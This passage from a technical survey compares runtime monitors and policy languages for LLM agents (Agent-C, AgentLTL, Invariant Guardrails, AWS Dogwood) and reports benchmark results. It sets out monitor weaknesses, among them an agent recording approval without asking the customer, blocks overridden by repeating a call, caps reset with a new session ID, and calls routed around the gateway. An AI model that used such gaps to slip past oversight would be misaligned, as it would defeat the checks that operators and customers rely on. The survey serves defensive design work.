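The confirmation rule has a different weakness. Before the agent cancels or changes anything, it must list the details and get an explicit "yes" from the customer. A monitor of tool calls can't detect whether the customer agreed, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool called *action_confirmed*, which the agent calls to record approval. The rule for cancelling an order requires an earlier *action_confirmed* call for the same order. The trace complies even if the model makes that call without asking the customer, so 100% compliance with this rule shows only that the model always recorded an approval.

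The same rule could make the unguarded agents look worse than they were. If the scoring applied it to them too, an agent that had the customer's "yes" but didn't call the extra tool would count as non-compliant. This may explain part of the very low rates for the Qwen3 models, although the paper doesn't break the violations down by rule.

Some parts of the policy cover behavior that the trace doesn't record. For example, the agent must not invent information or give subjective recommendations, but it can do either in an ordinary message without calling a tool.

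### What the harm measure adds

For each adversarial task, Kamath and colleagues listed by hand the calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. The table gives the compliance rate followed by the harm rate.

| Model and tasks | No guard | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 70.6% / 13.7% | 66.7% / 19.6% | 98.0% / 2.0% | 100% / 0% |
| Qwen3-14B, retail | 60.4% / 22.9% | 66.2% / 11.8% | 84.3% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
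| Qwen3-8B, retail | 52.9% / 17.6% | 66.3% / 13.9% | 82.4% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 23.5% / 29.4% | not tested | not tested | 100% / 0% |
| GPT-5, retail | 70.6% / 3.9% | not tested | not tested | 100% / 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 84.3% / 5.9% | 90.2% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Qwen3-14B, airline | 74.5% / 13.7% | 100% / 0% | 87.5% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 62.1% / 15.0% | 72.1% / 6.0% | 85.7% / 14.3% | 100% / 0% |
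| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 47.1% / 11.8% | not tested | not tested | 100% / 0% |
| GPT-5, airline | 78.4% / 2.0% | not tested | not tested | 100% / 0% |

The harm rate counts only violations that matched the attacker's goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a guard broke a rule in 13 of the 17 retail attacks, but the attacker succeeded in only five. AgentSpec's lower compliance rates look less serious by this measure, because it had no harmful runs in four of its six settings. Each setting has only 17 tasks, so one task changes a rate by almost six percentage points. Some of the rates, such as 85.7%, are impossible with 17 tasks in three trials, so a few runs are apparently missing from the counts.

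The paper defines harm in two ways. In the benchmark description, a run is harmful if the agent makes the listed malicious calls, but in the list of metrics, the agent must also have broken the policy. Agent-C's 0% is separate evidence that the rules stop these 34 attacks only under the broader definition, because under the stricter one it follows automatically from 100% compliance, even if an attacker exploited a gap in the rules. Two of the retail attacks try to switch an order's payment to a gift card the customer doesn't have. None tries to send a refund to such a card, so the benchmark doesn't test the gap in the refund rule under either definition.

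## AgentLTL: one set of formulas for scoring and for blocking

Kamath and colleagues count a run as compliant or non-compliant, so an agent that breaks one of twenty rules gets the same verdict as an agent that breaks all twenty. AgentLTL, which Elkoussy and Perez published in July 2026, instead uses its formulas to give each finished trace a compliance score between 0 and 1. No language model judges the trace, so the same trace always gets the same score. A developer can also use the same formulas to block calls while the agent runs, or use the score as a reward in training.

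### The formulas

The basic statements of AgentLTL are predicates about calls. The main ones are:

| Predicate | True if |
|---|---|
| Called(t) | the agent called tool t |
| CalledN(t, n, =) | it called t exactly n times (≥, ≤, > and < also work) |
| CalledWith(t, a) | at least one call to t had the arguments a |
| CalledWithResult(t, r, a) | at least one such call returned r |
| Before(t₁, t₂) | the first call to t₁ came before the first call to t₂ |
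| InOrder(t₁, …, tₖ) | the calls occur in this order, possibly with others in between |
| WithinSteps(t₁, t₂, k) | t₂ follows the first call to t₁ within k positions |
| BranchCalled(t₁, t₂) | the agent called t₁ and never called t₂ |
| Predicate(f) | the developer's own function f returns true |

Developers can join predicates with "and", "or" and "not" and apply the usual temporal operators. The temporal operators add less than one would expect because, by the published definition, every built-in predicate depends on the whole trace and so has the same truth value at every position. For example, "always Called(open)" and "eventually Called(open)" both mean that the agent opened an order at some point.

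This matters for the identification rule. Suppose a developer copies it from the first section and writes Called(open) and Called(identify) for the two events:

(¬Called(open) U Called(identify)) ∨ G ¬Called(open)

The formula is true of any trace that contains both calls, whichever came first. The order has to come from a predicate instead:

¬Called(open) ∨ Before(identify, open)

This version catches an agent that never tries to identify the customer before opening the order. However, it accepts the bad trace from the first section, in which the identification call came first but failed, because Before compares only tool names. To require a successful identification, the developer must write a function, as in AgentSpec. Such a function also receives the current position in the trace, so the temporal operators do affect it.

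Quantifiers range over a finite list of values from the trace. For example, the rule that the agent must process every number it has received is

for every x in *numbers*: CalledWith(tool_b, {i: x})

If the list is empty, the formula is true, so an agent that never fetches any numbers satisfies the rule.

Elkoussy and Perez ran into this problem in a side experiment with 160 questions about the source code of 16 Python projects. Their rule required that every file, function or class named in an answer appear in a file the agent had read. A refusal names nothing, so it passes. Under a strict prompt to use only what it had read, Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, gave passing answers less than 4% of the time, and 91.7% of those passing answers were refusals. With the ordinary prompt, it answered about half the questions correctly, but none of its answers passed. Elkoussy and Perez suspect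 that models answer such questions from memory. The rule is also strict, since one unmatched name fails even a long answer.

### Computing the score

Each constraint has a weight, and the compliance score is

C = (total weight of the satisfied constraints) / (total weight of all constraints)

In a published example, the agent calls tool_a and receives the numbers 8, 2 and 46. It passes each number to tool_b, which returns 11 every time, and then calls tool_d to add the three results, which gives 33. This trace has six constraints with a total weight of 17. The table compares it with three invented variants and shortens the tool names to letters.

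| Constraint | Weight | a b b b d | a d b b b | a b b d | a b d b b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tool_a called | 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| tool_d called | 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| tool_a before tool_d | 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| tool_b before tool_d | 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| at least three branch calls | 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| at least three calls to tool_b | 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
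| Score | 17 | 17/17 = 1.00 | 13/17 = 0.76 | 11/17 = 0.65 | 17/17 = 1.00 |

The last variant gets a full score even though the agent added up the results when it had only one of them. This is because `Before` checks only the first call to each tool, and the first `tool_b` call preceded `tool_d`. An `InOrder` constraint listing all five calls would catch the mistake.

A high score is therefore weaker evidence than a high compliance rate. An agent that opened an order for a stranger but followed nineteen other rules of equal weight would score 0.95. That is acceptable for measuring how well a model follows procedures, but a shop would want to know which rule the agent broke.

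### Which constraints work on a prefix

The benchmark sorts its constraints into six layers. The last column below applies the bad-prefix test from the first section to the published definitions.

| Layer | Example | Weight | When a prefix refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, branch | call tool_b and never tool_c | 2 | at the first call to tool_c |
| L2, arguments from the prompt | call tool_a with the seed 42 | 1.5 | never |
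| L3, sequence | a, b, b, b, d in this order | 4 | never |
| L4, pair order | tool_a before tool_d | 3 | if tool_d comes first |
| L5, count | exactly three calls to tool_b | 3 | at the fourth call |
| L6, exact arguments | the third call has the arguments 2 and 0 | 1 | if that call has others |

No prefix can refute the L2 and L3 examples because the agent can still make the right calls later. Even a trace that starts with tool_d satisfies the sequence if the agent then completes the whole procedure.

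Some checks in the other layers also have to wait until the run ends. A Before formula is false if either call is missing, so a run that never reaches tool_d breaks "tool_a before tool_d", but the agent could still call tool_d at any point before then. MENTOR, the monitor of Anand and colleagues, can act on such omissions earlier. Like the household robot's monitor, it refuses to let the agent finish while a required step is missing. After a preset number of calls it stops refusing, so an agent that ignores its advice can still leave the procedure incomplete.

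### The benchmark

Elkoussy and Perez tested whether models can follow a written procedure exactly. Their benchmark has 12 templates built from loops, branches and lists, each at five levels of difficulty. The tools have names such as tool_a and do integer arithmetic, so world knowledge doesn't help.

One template asks the agent to call tool_a with 1, 2, 3 and so on, add each even result to a total, add twice each odd result, and stop once the total reaches a target. The target is 10 at the lowest level and 200 at the highest. At the lowest level, the tool returns 2 and then 5, so the total is 2 + 10 = 12, and the agent should stop after two calls. Across the templates, runs need about 3 to 10 calls at the lowest level and up to 50 at the highest.

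For each task, the software carries out the procedure itself, records a reference trace with the correct answer, and derives the constraints from that trace. Seven models, with 26 billion to a trillion parameters, each did 360 runs without enforcement and 360 under each of two enforcement settings. That makes six runs for every combination of template and level.

Because the constraints come from the reference trace, the monitor has something close to an answer key. It can reject a fourth call to tool_b because the correct solution has three. A shop has no reference trace for a new customer's request, so experts would have to write more general rules, which would probably help the agent less.

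### Block-and-warn and soft-block

Under block-and-warn, the monitor blocks a call that violates a constraint and sends the agent a warning. If the agent's next call uses the same tool and the same arguments, the monitor treats it as a deliberate override and lets it run. If the agent changes the call but still violates a constraint, it gets another warning and would have to repeat the changed call to override the block.

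Block-and-warn therefore corrects an agent only if it heeds the warning. In the shop, an agent could open order 88 for an unidentified customer by proposing the call twice. It might do so without intending to override the rule, like the agents that kept repeating blocked calls in Anand and colleagues' tests.

Soft-block never executes the violating call. It returns an error message so that the agent can try something else, and ends the run after three violations of the same constraint, though a developer can change this limit. AgentLTL also has a setting that only logs violations and a "hard stop" that ends the run at the first violation. Elkoussy and Perez didn't test the hard stop.

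The models seldom used the override. Under block-and-warn, the agent repeated the call after only 2.4% of the 135,223 logged violations. But that total is about 54 violations per run, so a single call was probably often counted several times. An agent that gave up the blocked call may also have then proposed another forbidden one.

The log also gives reason to doubt that scoring and blocking use the same rules. About 92% of the violations came from L2 and L3, the two layers that no prefix should be able to refute. The running monitor must apply a stricter test to them than the published formulas do, perhaps by comparing each call with the next one in the reference trace. None of the violations came from L4, where a prefix can reveal a violation. Elkoussy and Perez say only that no run triggered L4's checks. If the monitor acts on the first violation it finds, it may have found L3 violations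 first.

### Results

Each cell gives the mean compliance score, followed by the share of runs with the correct final answer.

| Model | No enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 / 32.5% | 0.717 / 30.0% | 0.623 / 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 / 50.8% | 0.961 / 91.1% | 0.877 / 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 / 43.3% | 0.829 / 40.3% | 0.799 / 41.9% |
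| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 / 55.6% | 0.867 / 78.6% | 0.530 / 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 / 98.9% | 0.896 / 84.2% | 0.937 / 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 / 94.4% | 0.823 / 71.1% | 0.739 / 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 / 82.8% | 0.891 / 76.7% | 0.724 / 59.7% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models, most of all for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It lowered compliance for the two Qwen models, which had the highest scores to begin with.

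Block-and-warn had a less favourable effect on accuracy, which rose for only two of the seven models, Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It fell for the other five, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 23 percentage points. The two gains were large enough to raise the average across all seven models from 65% to 67%. Elkoussy and Perez nevertheless write that block-and-warn helps most models on both compliance and accuracy.

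They also call soft-block the worst setting for most models, which would mean at least four of the seven. It had the worst compliance for only three (Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6). It had the worst accuracy for five, and all seven gave fewer correct answers than without enforcement. Part of the damage occurs because an agent whose run has ended can't make the remaining calls, so every constraint that needs them fails. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, passed 65% of the branch checks without enforcement but only 21% under soft-block.

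Without enforcement, the models were weakest on the two ordering layers, L3 and L4. Every model had its lowest pass rate on L3, between 11% and 69%, and its second lowest on L4. Every model passed at least 65% of the checks in each of the other layers. Block-and-warn improved both ordering layers for all seven models, but six of them did worse on exact arguments.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results show that a wrong order doesn't always matter. Without enforcement, it passed 15% of the sequence checks but 96% of the exact-argument checks, and it nearly always got the right answer. It evidently made almost all the right calls, but in a different order from the reference trace or several at once. Elkoussy and Perez report that models often batch calls that the procedure requires in sequence. With arithmetic tools, this is harmless if no call in the batch needs the result of another. In the shop, an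 agent that identified the customer and opened her order in the same step could disclose the order before checking whether the identification had succeeded.

Qwen3-Next, by contrast, scored 0.874 for compliance but found the correct answer in only 43% of runs. Without enforcement, compliance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.60 across models and templates, so measuring one is not a good substitute for measuring the other.

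Elkoussy and Perez also used the score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The training method generated 16 attempts at each of 300 tasks and rewarded the better ones. Half the reward was the compliance score, and the rest depended on the answer and on similarity to the reference trace. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and compliance from 0.562 to 0.775, while the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. Accuracy also improved by 38.5 percentage points on two types of procedure left out of training. The model still solved none of the tasks that combined nested loops with branches. Because the reward combined several measures, it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the formulas.

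### Stopping halfway through a procedure

Soft-block ends a run at the third violation, wherever it occurs. In the benchmark, only the answer is lost, because arithmetic tools have no lasting effects. In the shop, stopping could leave a customer with a registered return and no refund. For this reason, Elkoussy and Perez consider their two settings too simple for workflows with irreversible steps, where the right response may be to block, warn, undo earlier steps or call a human, depending on the case.

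*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that Schneider's limit also holds for gates that decide about each tool call before it takes effect, so a better test for individual calls wouldn't solve the problem. One of its examples is the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. Once the gate has allowed a payment, it can't take the money back or make the agent confirm. If it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed.

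In Ray's model, blocking a call never violates a safety property, because a blocked call has no outside effect. The customer's missing refund doesn't contradict this. The refund could still follow the registered return, so a return without a refund isn't a bad prefix, and a monitor that ends the run at that point breaks no safety rule.

Developers can avoid some of these cases by running checks earlier. If the refund rule depends on the payment method, they can require the agent to verify the method before it registers the return. A refusal then comes before the first lasting change. This doesn't help with problems that appear only later, such as a payment service that stops responding.

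Another approach is to hold back lasting changes until the whole task has passed its checks. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) borrows this idea from databases, where a transaction takes effect completely or not at all. While the agent works, Cordon makes local changes in a separate copy and keeps messages and other outward actions in an outbox. At the end, it checks the combined result and either releases everything or discards it. In the shop example, an aborted run would leave neither a return nor a refund.

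In its developers' tests, Cordon stopped policy violations in all 45 workflows where harm came from a combination of steps, such as a secret from a log file ending up in a team message. Without protection, the agent violated the policy in all 45, and versions of existing defences stopped 14 of those violations. A smaller test of recovery after an abort used five fixed sequences of actions, and all 15 checks of whether work could resume succeeded.

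However, Cordon can restore only local state. It can't take back an outward action after releasing it, so a failure between two releases could still leave a return without a refund. Staging also has the problem that Ligatti and colleagues described for delayed actions. If the refund call needs a number that the shop's system issues only after it registers the return, the agent can't prepare both calls in advance. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) describes the same difficulty, which arises because agents put their workflows together as they go and often use outside services that don't support transactions.

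Once a step has taken effect, the system can only compensate for it with a new action that offsets it, such as cancelling the return the shop registered. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) builds on the principle that a system that can't restore its exact earlier state should at least reach an acceptable one through retries and compensation. It criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to find the compensating action and its arguments, because the model can get these wrong too. A developer can instead specify the compensating call for each tool in advance, but some calls have none. For example, the shop can't withdraw a customer's address once a stranger has read it.

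## Sequence rules in products: Invariant Guardrails and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Two companies have built sequence rules into products. The start-up Invariant Labs released Invariant Guardrails in 2025, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) added temporal policies to its agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore, in August 2026. Almost all the public information about both products comes from the vendors, so it describes what the rules are meant to do but gives little evidence of how well they work.

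### Invariant Guardrails

A rule in Invariant Guardrails describes a forbidden pattern in the trace and the error to raise when the pattern occurs. The trace consists of messages, tool calls and tool outputs, in a format that Invariant Labs' *Agents and Traces* derives from OpenAI's chat format. One rule in Invariant Labs' documentation stops an agent from sending email after it has read a suspicious message. With different names, it is

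```
raise "No email after a suspicious inbox" if:
    (result: ToolOutput) -> (mail: ToolCall)
    result is tool:get_inbox
    prompt_injection(result.content)
    mail is tool:send_email
```

The line with the arrow matches a tool output followed by a tool call. The other lines require that the output came from the inbox, that a built-in detector found a prompt injection in it (text planted to hijack the agent), and that the later call sends an email. If all these conditions hold, the rule raises the error. In LTL, the rule is G (suspicious_inbox → G ¬send_email), a safety property much like Schneider's rule against sending messages after a file read.

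According to Invariant Labs' *Dataflow Rules*, the arrow detects flows and the order of operations. In this rule, it checks only the order, because no line compares the outgoing email with the contents of the inbox. An agent that read a suspicious message and then tried to send an unrelated lunch invitation would also trigger the error. This caution is reasonable because a language model reads the whole conversation before it writes a call, so the planted text could have influenced the invitation too.

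If the rule's detector misses an injection, the email goes out. If it raises a false alarm, the agent can't send email for the rest of the trace. Without the detector line, the rule would forbid every email after the agent reads the inbox, which would make an email assistant nearly useless.

Rules can also specify how many times an action repeats. An example in Invariant Labs' launch post raises an error when an agent follows one status check with two to ten more, a sign that it is stuck in a loop.

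The checker runs in Invariant Gateway, which sits between the agent and the models and tools it uses, so developers don't have to change the agent's code. Invariant Labs' *Securing Agents with Rules* suggests that a separate team could maintain the rules. Snyk, which sells security software for developers, acquired Invariant Labs in June 2025.

### Cedar: one request at a time

AWS also puts its checks in a gateway. AgentCore is its platform for building and running agents, and AgentCore Gateway passes agents' calls to tools, many of which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that companies could attach rules written in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language, to the gateway.

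A Cedar rule either permits or forbids a kind of request. The gateway allows a request if at least one "permit" applies and no "forbid" does, so it denies anything the rules don't mention. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is meant to let only a user named John process refunds, up to and including $500. However, the published code requires the amount to be less than 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

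Cedar is stateless. As InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains, the same request always gets the same answer, whatever happened before. This makes Cedar rules easy to audit and analyse, but it also gives them the same weakness as the allowlist in the first section. For example, Cedar can limit each of John's refunds but not their total.

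### What temporal policies add

AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes an agent that looks up a customer, invents a different account number and transfers money to it. Each call passes a stateless check. To catch such mistakes, the gateway now keeps a history of each session (the requests that share a session ID).

AWS calls the new rule language Dogwood. Every Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule, and a developer can add a "temporal" block with conditions on the history. The history contains three kinds of event, which AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* defines as follows:

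- *request*: the agent made an authorized call. The event contains the call's arguments.
- *response*: the tool completed the call successfully. The event also contains the result.
- *error*: the gateway denied the call, or the tool failed.

The main operators are "formerly within" (a matching event occurred in the given period), "since within" (a condition has held since some event), "count" and "sum". They come from metric first-order temporal logic, which adds time limits to a temporal logic with variables. When a request arrives, the interpreter evaluates the temporal condition against the history and passes the result to Cedar as an extra fact about the request. Cedar then decides as before.

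All these operators refer to the past, so the monitor, unlike Agent-C's solver, doesn't have to check whether later events could still satisfy the rule. But developers can't use them to require that something happen later. InfoQ reports that AWS plans to add rules that can.

### Order of steps and matching arguments

AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* contains a close relative of the shop's identification rule. A bank's agent may transfer money only if it has verified the caller for the same account in the last 15 minutes. In shortened form:

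```
permit (principal, action == transfer, resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 15m verify::response {
        eventResource: resource,
        input.account: context.input.account,
        output.verified: true
    }
};
```

"context.input.account" is the account in the proposed transfer, and "input.account" is the account in the earlier verification. The rule rejects a transfer after a failed verification, because "verified" would be false, and after a successful verification of another account. The "eventResource" line ties the condition to the same gateway. AWS's authoring guide requires this line in every temporal condition, but the original version of this example omits it.

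Arguments can also be matched with an earlier tool's result. Another documented rule allows a transfer only to an account that a balance lookup returned in the last hour:

| Calls in the session | Last call |
|---|---|
| transfer to account A | denied |
| look up account A, transfer to A | allowed |
| look up account A, transfer to B | denied |

The lookup needs its own "permit". Otherwise the gateway denies it and records an error, and no transfer can satisfy the rule. The rule stops an agent from using an account number it invented, but an attacker who has an account at the bank could persuade the agent to look up that account first.

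For longer procedures, a developer writes one rule per step. If *b* requires *a* within five minutes and *c* requires *b* within five minutes, the agent has to call *a*, then *b*, then *c*. But the result of *a* may be almost ten minutes old when *c* runs, because no rule limits the time between *a* and *c*.

### A cap on total spending

The documented spending rule forbids a transfer when the total requested over the last five minutes, including the current request, reaches 3,000. If three transfers of 1,000 are requested within five minutes, the gateway allows the first two and denies the third.

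Concurrent calls make the choice of event important. InfoQ retells an AWS example in which an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at once, under a cap of $5,000. None has finished when the gateway checks the next:

| Transfer | Total of completed transfers | Total of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0, allowed | $2,000, allowed |
| 2 | $0, allowed | $4,000, allowed |
| 3 | $0, allowed | $6,000, denied |

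The two versions of the rule differ by one word, "response" or "request". Counting requests is safer, but it includes transfers that the gateway allowed and the bank's system then rejected.

AWS's documentation is inconsistent on whether a request that the gateway denied also counts. According to the authoring guide, the gateway records a "request" event for each authorized request. According to the page on natural-language rules, denied attempts are requests as well. Suppose the agent has transferred 1,000 under the cap of 3,000, mistakenly proposes 5,000 and is denied, then proposes 500. If only authorized requests count, the total is 1,500 and the transfer goes through. If denied requests count too, the total is 6,500, and the agent can't transfer anything until the earlier requests drop out of the five-minute window.

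### Human approval

The documentation has a pattern for approvals that work only once:

¬*transfer completed* since within 1h *approval completed*

This holds if an approval arrived within the last hour and no transfer has finished since. After a transfer finishes, the next one needs a new approval. But as written, the approval covers a transfer of any amount to anyone.

A different rule, in AWS's *Temporal policies*, permits a share sale only if someone approved the same stock and the same number of shares in the last hour. But the agent could repeat that sale until the hour is over. A developer would want to combine the two rules by requiring the approval in the "since" rule to match the stock and number of shares.

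As defined, the single-use rule also lets one approval cover two transfers if the agent sends them at the same time, because neither has finished when the gateway checks the other. Replacing "response" with "request" doesn't help, because the current request is part of the history and would block itself.

These rules can provide stronger evidence of consent than Agent-C's *action_confirmed* call, which the model makes on its own. The approval can come from a tool that asks a supervisor, so the agent can request approval but can't grant it, as long as the tool actually asks a person.

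### Errors in AWS's own example

AWS's August post applies these patterns to an imaginary private-banking assistant with seven requirements. Several of the published rules don't do what the text claims:

- The $60,000 cap on trades adds up a field from price lookups.
- The rule on portfolio IDs compares client profile IDs and never examines the portfolio.
- The rule that should withdraw trading rights after 15 minutes without contact from an adviser has "unless" where it needs "when". It therefore permits trades only after the adviser has been away that long.

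Even if AWS corrected these three rules, an agent with a fresh price quote could trade above the cap. All seven requirements use "permit", and under the documented semantics one applicable "permit" is enough, so satisfying the freshness rule would allow the trade. The post instead states that a trade goes ahead if all policies permit it. Developers can avoid this problem by writing limits as "forbid" rules, as the documentation does for its spending cap, or by putting every condition into a single "permit".

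### Sessions and missing history

The caller chooses the session ID, so the application decides when the history starts again. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* recommends a new session for each conversation. A session expires after 24 hours without activity, and a temporal condition can cover at most 24 hours.

An empty history affects the rules differently:

| Rule | Effect of a new session |
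|---|---|
| transfer only after verification | denied until the agent verifies the caller again |
| total transfers below 3,000 | the full amount is available again |
| no outside message after reading patient data | allowed |

Starting a new session therefore weakens caps and bans but not required steps. Long sessions can weaken required steps. If a shop used one session for all its customers under a single login, an identification in one conversation could allow an order in another. AWS suggests one session per user for daily budgets, but no rule can add up spending across several sessions.

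AWS concedes that a limit of this kind is not a security control against a caller who can pick a new session ID. If the agent runs on AgentCore Runtime, AWS's hosting service, the ID travels in a signed token that the agent can't alter. But if the agent's code calls the gateway directly, a bug in that code or an attacker who controls it could reset every such limit by changing the ID.

The gateway also ties each session to the caller's login, so two users with the same session ID have separate histories. Without authentication, they share one history, and AWS describes temporal policies on unauthenticated gateways as advisory.

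AWS's pages are again inconsistent, this time about requests with no session ID. According to the August post, the gateway creates an ID, which would give the request an empty history. But the gateway never creates one according to two documentation pages, and the request fails if any temporal policy exists. The documented behaviour is safer, since a request without an ID would otherwise escape every ban.

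When a company adds or changes a temporal policy, the gateway ends all active sessions, and the next request gets an error. The application then has to start a new session with an empty history. If a healthcare agent had already read a patient's record, the record could still be in the model's conversation, but the new session's history would not include the read, so the ban on outside messages would no longer apply.

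According to the August post, a session can have only one authorization request in progress at a time, but the post doesn't say whether a second request waits or fails. The documentation warns that temporal enforcement "fails" if the gateway lacks permission to obtain its identity token, but doesn't say whether calls then pass or stop. A bank would need to test this before relying on the rules.

### Calls outside the gateway

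AWS describes its policies as impossible to bypass because they run outside the agent's code. This is true only for calls that go through the gateway, because the monitor must receive every relevant step, as Schneider's condition states.

AWS addressed this limitation in October 2026 with Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents on a developer's own computer. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) reports that the sandbox sends shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints that share one history. A Dogwood rule can therefore block web requests after the agent reads a customer file, whether through a shell command or a Python program. Such a rule does not cover files that the developer lets the agent access directly, because reading them is not recorded in the history.

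### Analysis and measurements

AWS's tools can analyse a set of Cedar rules mathematically, but InfoQ reports that they can't do this for temporal conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that drafts policies and deploys them to the gateway or Strands Box. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), it flags conflicting rules and shows which recorded calls a proposed change would block. The article doesn't specify whether Greenlight checks temporal conditions for conflicts. Even if it doesn't, replaying recorded calls could reveal mistakes like those in the banking example.

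Neither vendor appears to have published compliance rates, false-positive rates or the effect of its rules on task completion. AWS gives customers a metric for how long each temporal check takes but doesn't give a typical value. InfoQ notes that the time can grow with the length of the history. The companies named in the Greenlight announcement, including Delta Air Lines and the mortgage-software firm LoanLogics, mostly describe how they plan to use it.

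## What each language can and cannot express

Dogwood can add up an agent's transfers but can't require it to close a file. Agent-C can require the agent to close the file but can't add up the transfers. Five rules bring out most of the differences between the languages:

1. Identify the user before opening that user's order.
2. Never send data out after reading a confidential file, unless someone has approved it.
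3. Keep total refunds in a session under $500.
4. Close every opened file.
5. Run the test immediately after each edit.

The comparison also includes FORGE (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026), a research system that applies rules in the query language Datalog to a graph of recorded events. Its engine uses the recorded facts to decide before each action whether the rules allow or deny it.

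In the table, "direct" means that the language's own operators express the rule, and "code" means that a developer must write a function that examines the history. A function that only looks up a stored fact, such as an order's owner, doesn't count as code. The entries follow from the published definitions, not from tests.

| Language | 1 Identify | 2 Confidential | 3 Refunds | 4 Close | 5 Test |
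|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LTL | code | direct | code | direct for a fixed list of files | direct |
| AgentSpec | code | code | code | code | code |
| ShieldAgent | model | model | model | model | model |
| Agent-C | direct | code | code | direct | code |
| AgentLTL | code | code | code | direct, but misses reopened files | code |
| Dogwood | direct if the history shows the owner | direct | direct | no | direct |
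| FORGE (Datalog) | direct | direct | code | no | direct |

"Model" means a language model judges the history. Chen and colleagues' guard keeps a cache of recent interactions for this purpose. The table leaves out Invariant Guardrails because its example rules don't make clear how it would express a missing approval.

FORGE gets a "no" for rule 4 because it evaluates its policy only when the agent proposes an action. If a developer also made it intercept the end of the run, a rule could stop the agent from finishing with a file open.

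### Two rules in three languages

Here is rule 2, with invented names for the tools and functions:

```
Agent-C
  Before(send(to=r), state(secret_read(r)) == true,
         approve(to=a), a == r)

AgentSpec
  rule @guard_send
  trigger send
  check secret_read
        !recipient_approved
  enforce stop
  end

AgentLTL
  G ¬Predicate(unapproved_send)
```

All three versions depend on functions that the rule doesn't show, but those functions do different amounts of the checking. In Agent-C, "secret_read" queries the file tool to find out whether the agent has read a file that recipient *r* may not see, so the file tool has to record this. The rule itself then requires an earlier approval for the same recipient. The AgentSpec version needs two functions, one for the read and one for the approval. In AgentLTL, a single function receives the whole trace and the position of the current call, and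 it does all the checking.

AgentLTL could do more of the work itself if confidential files had their own reading tool. Its InstanceBefore predicate compares the position of a particular call to one tool with that of a particular call to another. Since AgentLTL counts calls from zero, the rule would be

for every n in *sends*: ¬InstanceBefore(read_secret, 0, send, n) ∨ InstanceBefore(approve, 0, send, n)

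This compares only tool names, so one approval would cover every recipient.

Rule 4 needs less code:

```
Agent-C
  After(open(file=f), True, close(file=g), f == g)

AgentSpec
  rule @close_files
  trigger agent_finish
  check file_still_open
  enforce invoke_action(close_files)
  end

AgentLTL
  for every f in opened: CalledWith(close, {file: f})
```

Suppose the agent opens a file, closes it, opens it again and ends the run. AgentLTL's formula is true, because CalledWith only requires a matching call somewhere in the trace. Agent-C ends the run with an error, because no close follows the second opening. AgentSpec closes the file if "file_still_open" tracks reopened files.

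### Matching data, looking it up and adding it up

Rules 1 and 4 concern the same user or file in two different events. Plain LTL needs a separate formula for each user or file. Agent-C, Dogwood and Datalog can compare values from two events directly. AgentLTL also has variables, but each of its built-in predicates either matches arguments or compares positions. Rule 1 needs both at once, so it requires a custom function.

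Rule 1 also depends on who owns the order, which the trace may not show. Agent-C fetches the owner through the tools' read-only functions. FORGE can receive it as a fact about the shop or call an outside function. Dogwood has only the current request and the session's history, so an earlier result, such as a list of the customer's orders, has to show the owner. A developer could write a custom AgentLTL function that queries the shop's database, but then the same trace might get a different score after the data changed.

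Rule 3 is difficult for most of the languages because it needs a sum. Plain LTL can express it in principle, but the automaton would need 500 accepting states for whole-dollar refunds, one for each total from 0 to 499, or 50,000 if it counted cents. The formula would also need a separate basic statement for every possible amount, so in practice a developer would write a function that computes the total.

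Agent-C can add two numbers in a condition, but it can't add up a value over all the calls in a trace, so the refund tool has to keep the total itself. By the published definition, the conditions in a Forall predicate can use only a call's arguments, while those in Before can also use the tools' data, so a Forall rule can't check the total. The developer can instead write a Before rule that applies whenever a refund would bring the total to $500 or more and requires an earlier call that satisfies an impossible condition. No trace can meet that requirement, so Agent-C blocks the refund.

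AgentLTL's CalledN predicate counts calls but doesn't add up their amounts. A developer could approximate a cap on total refunds with a stricter rule that allows at most four refunds of at most $120 each. This keeps the total to $480 or less, but the agent would have to refuse a single refund of $200. Dogwood has a sum operator, so it can cap the total directly.

### What Agent-C's predicates leave out

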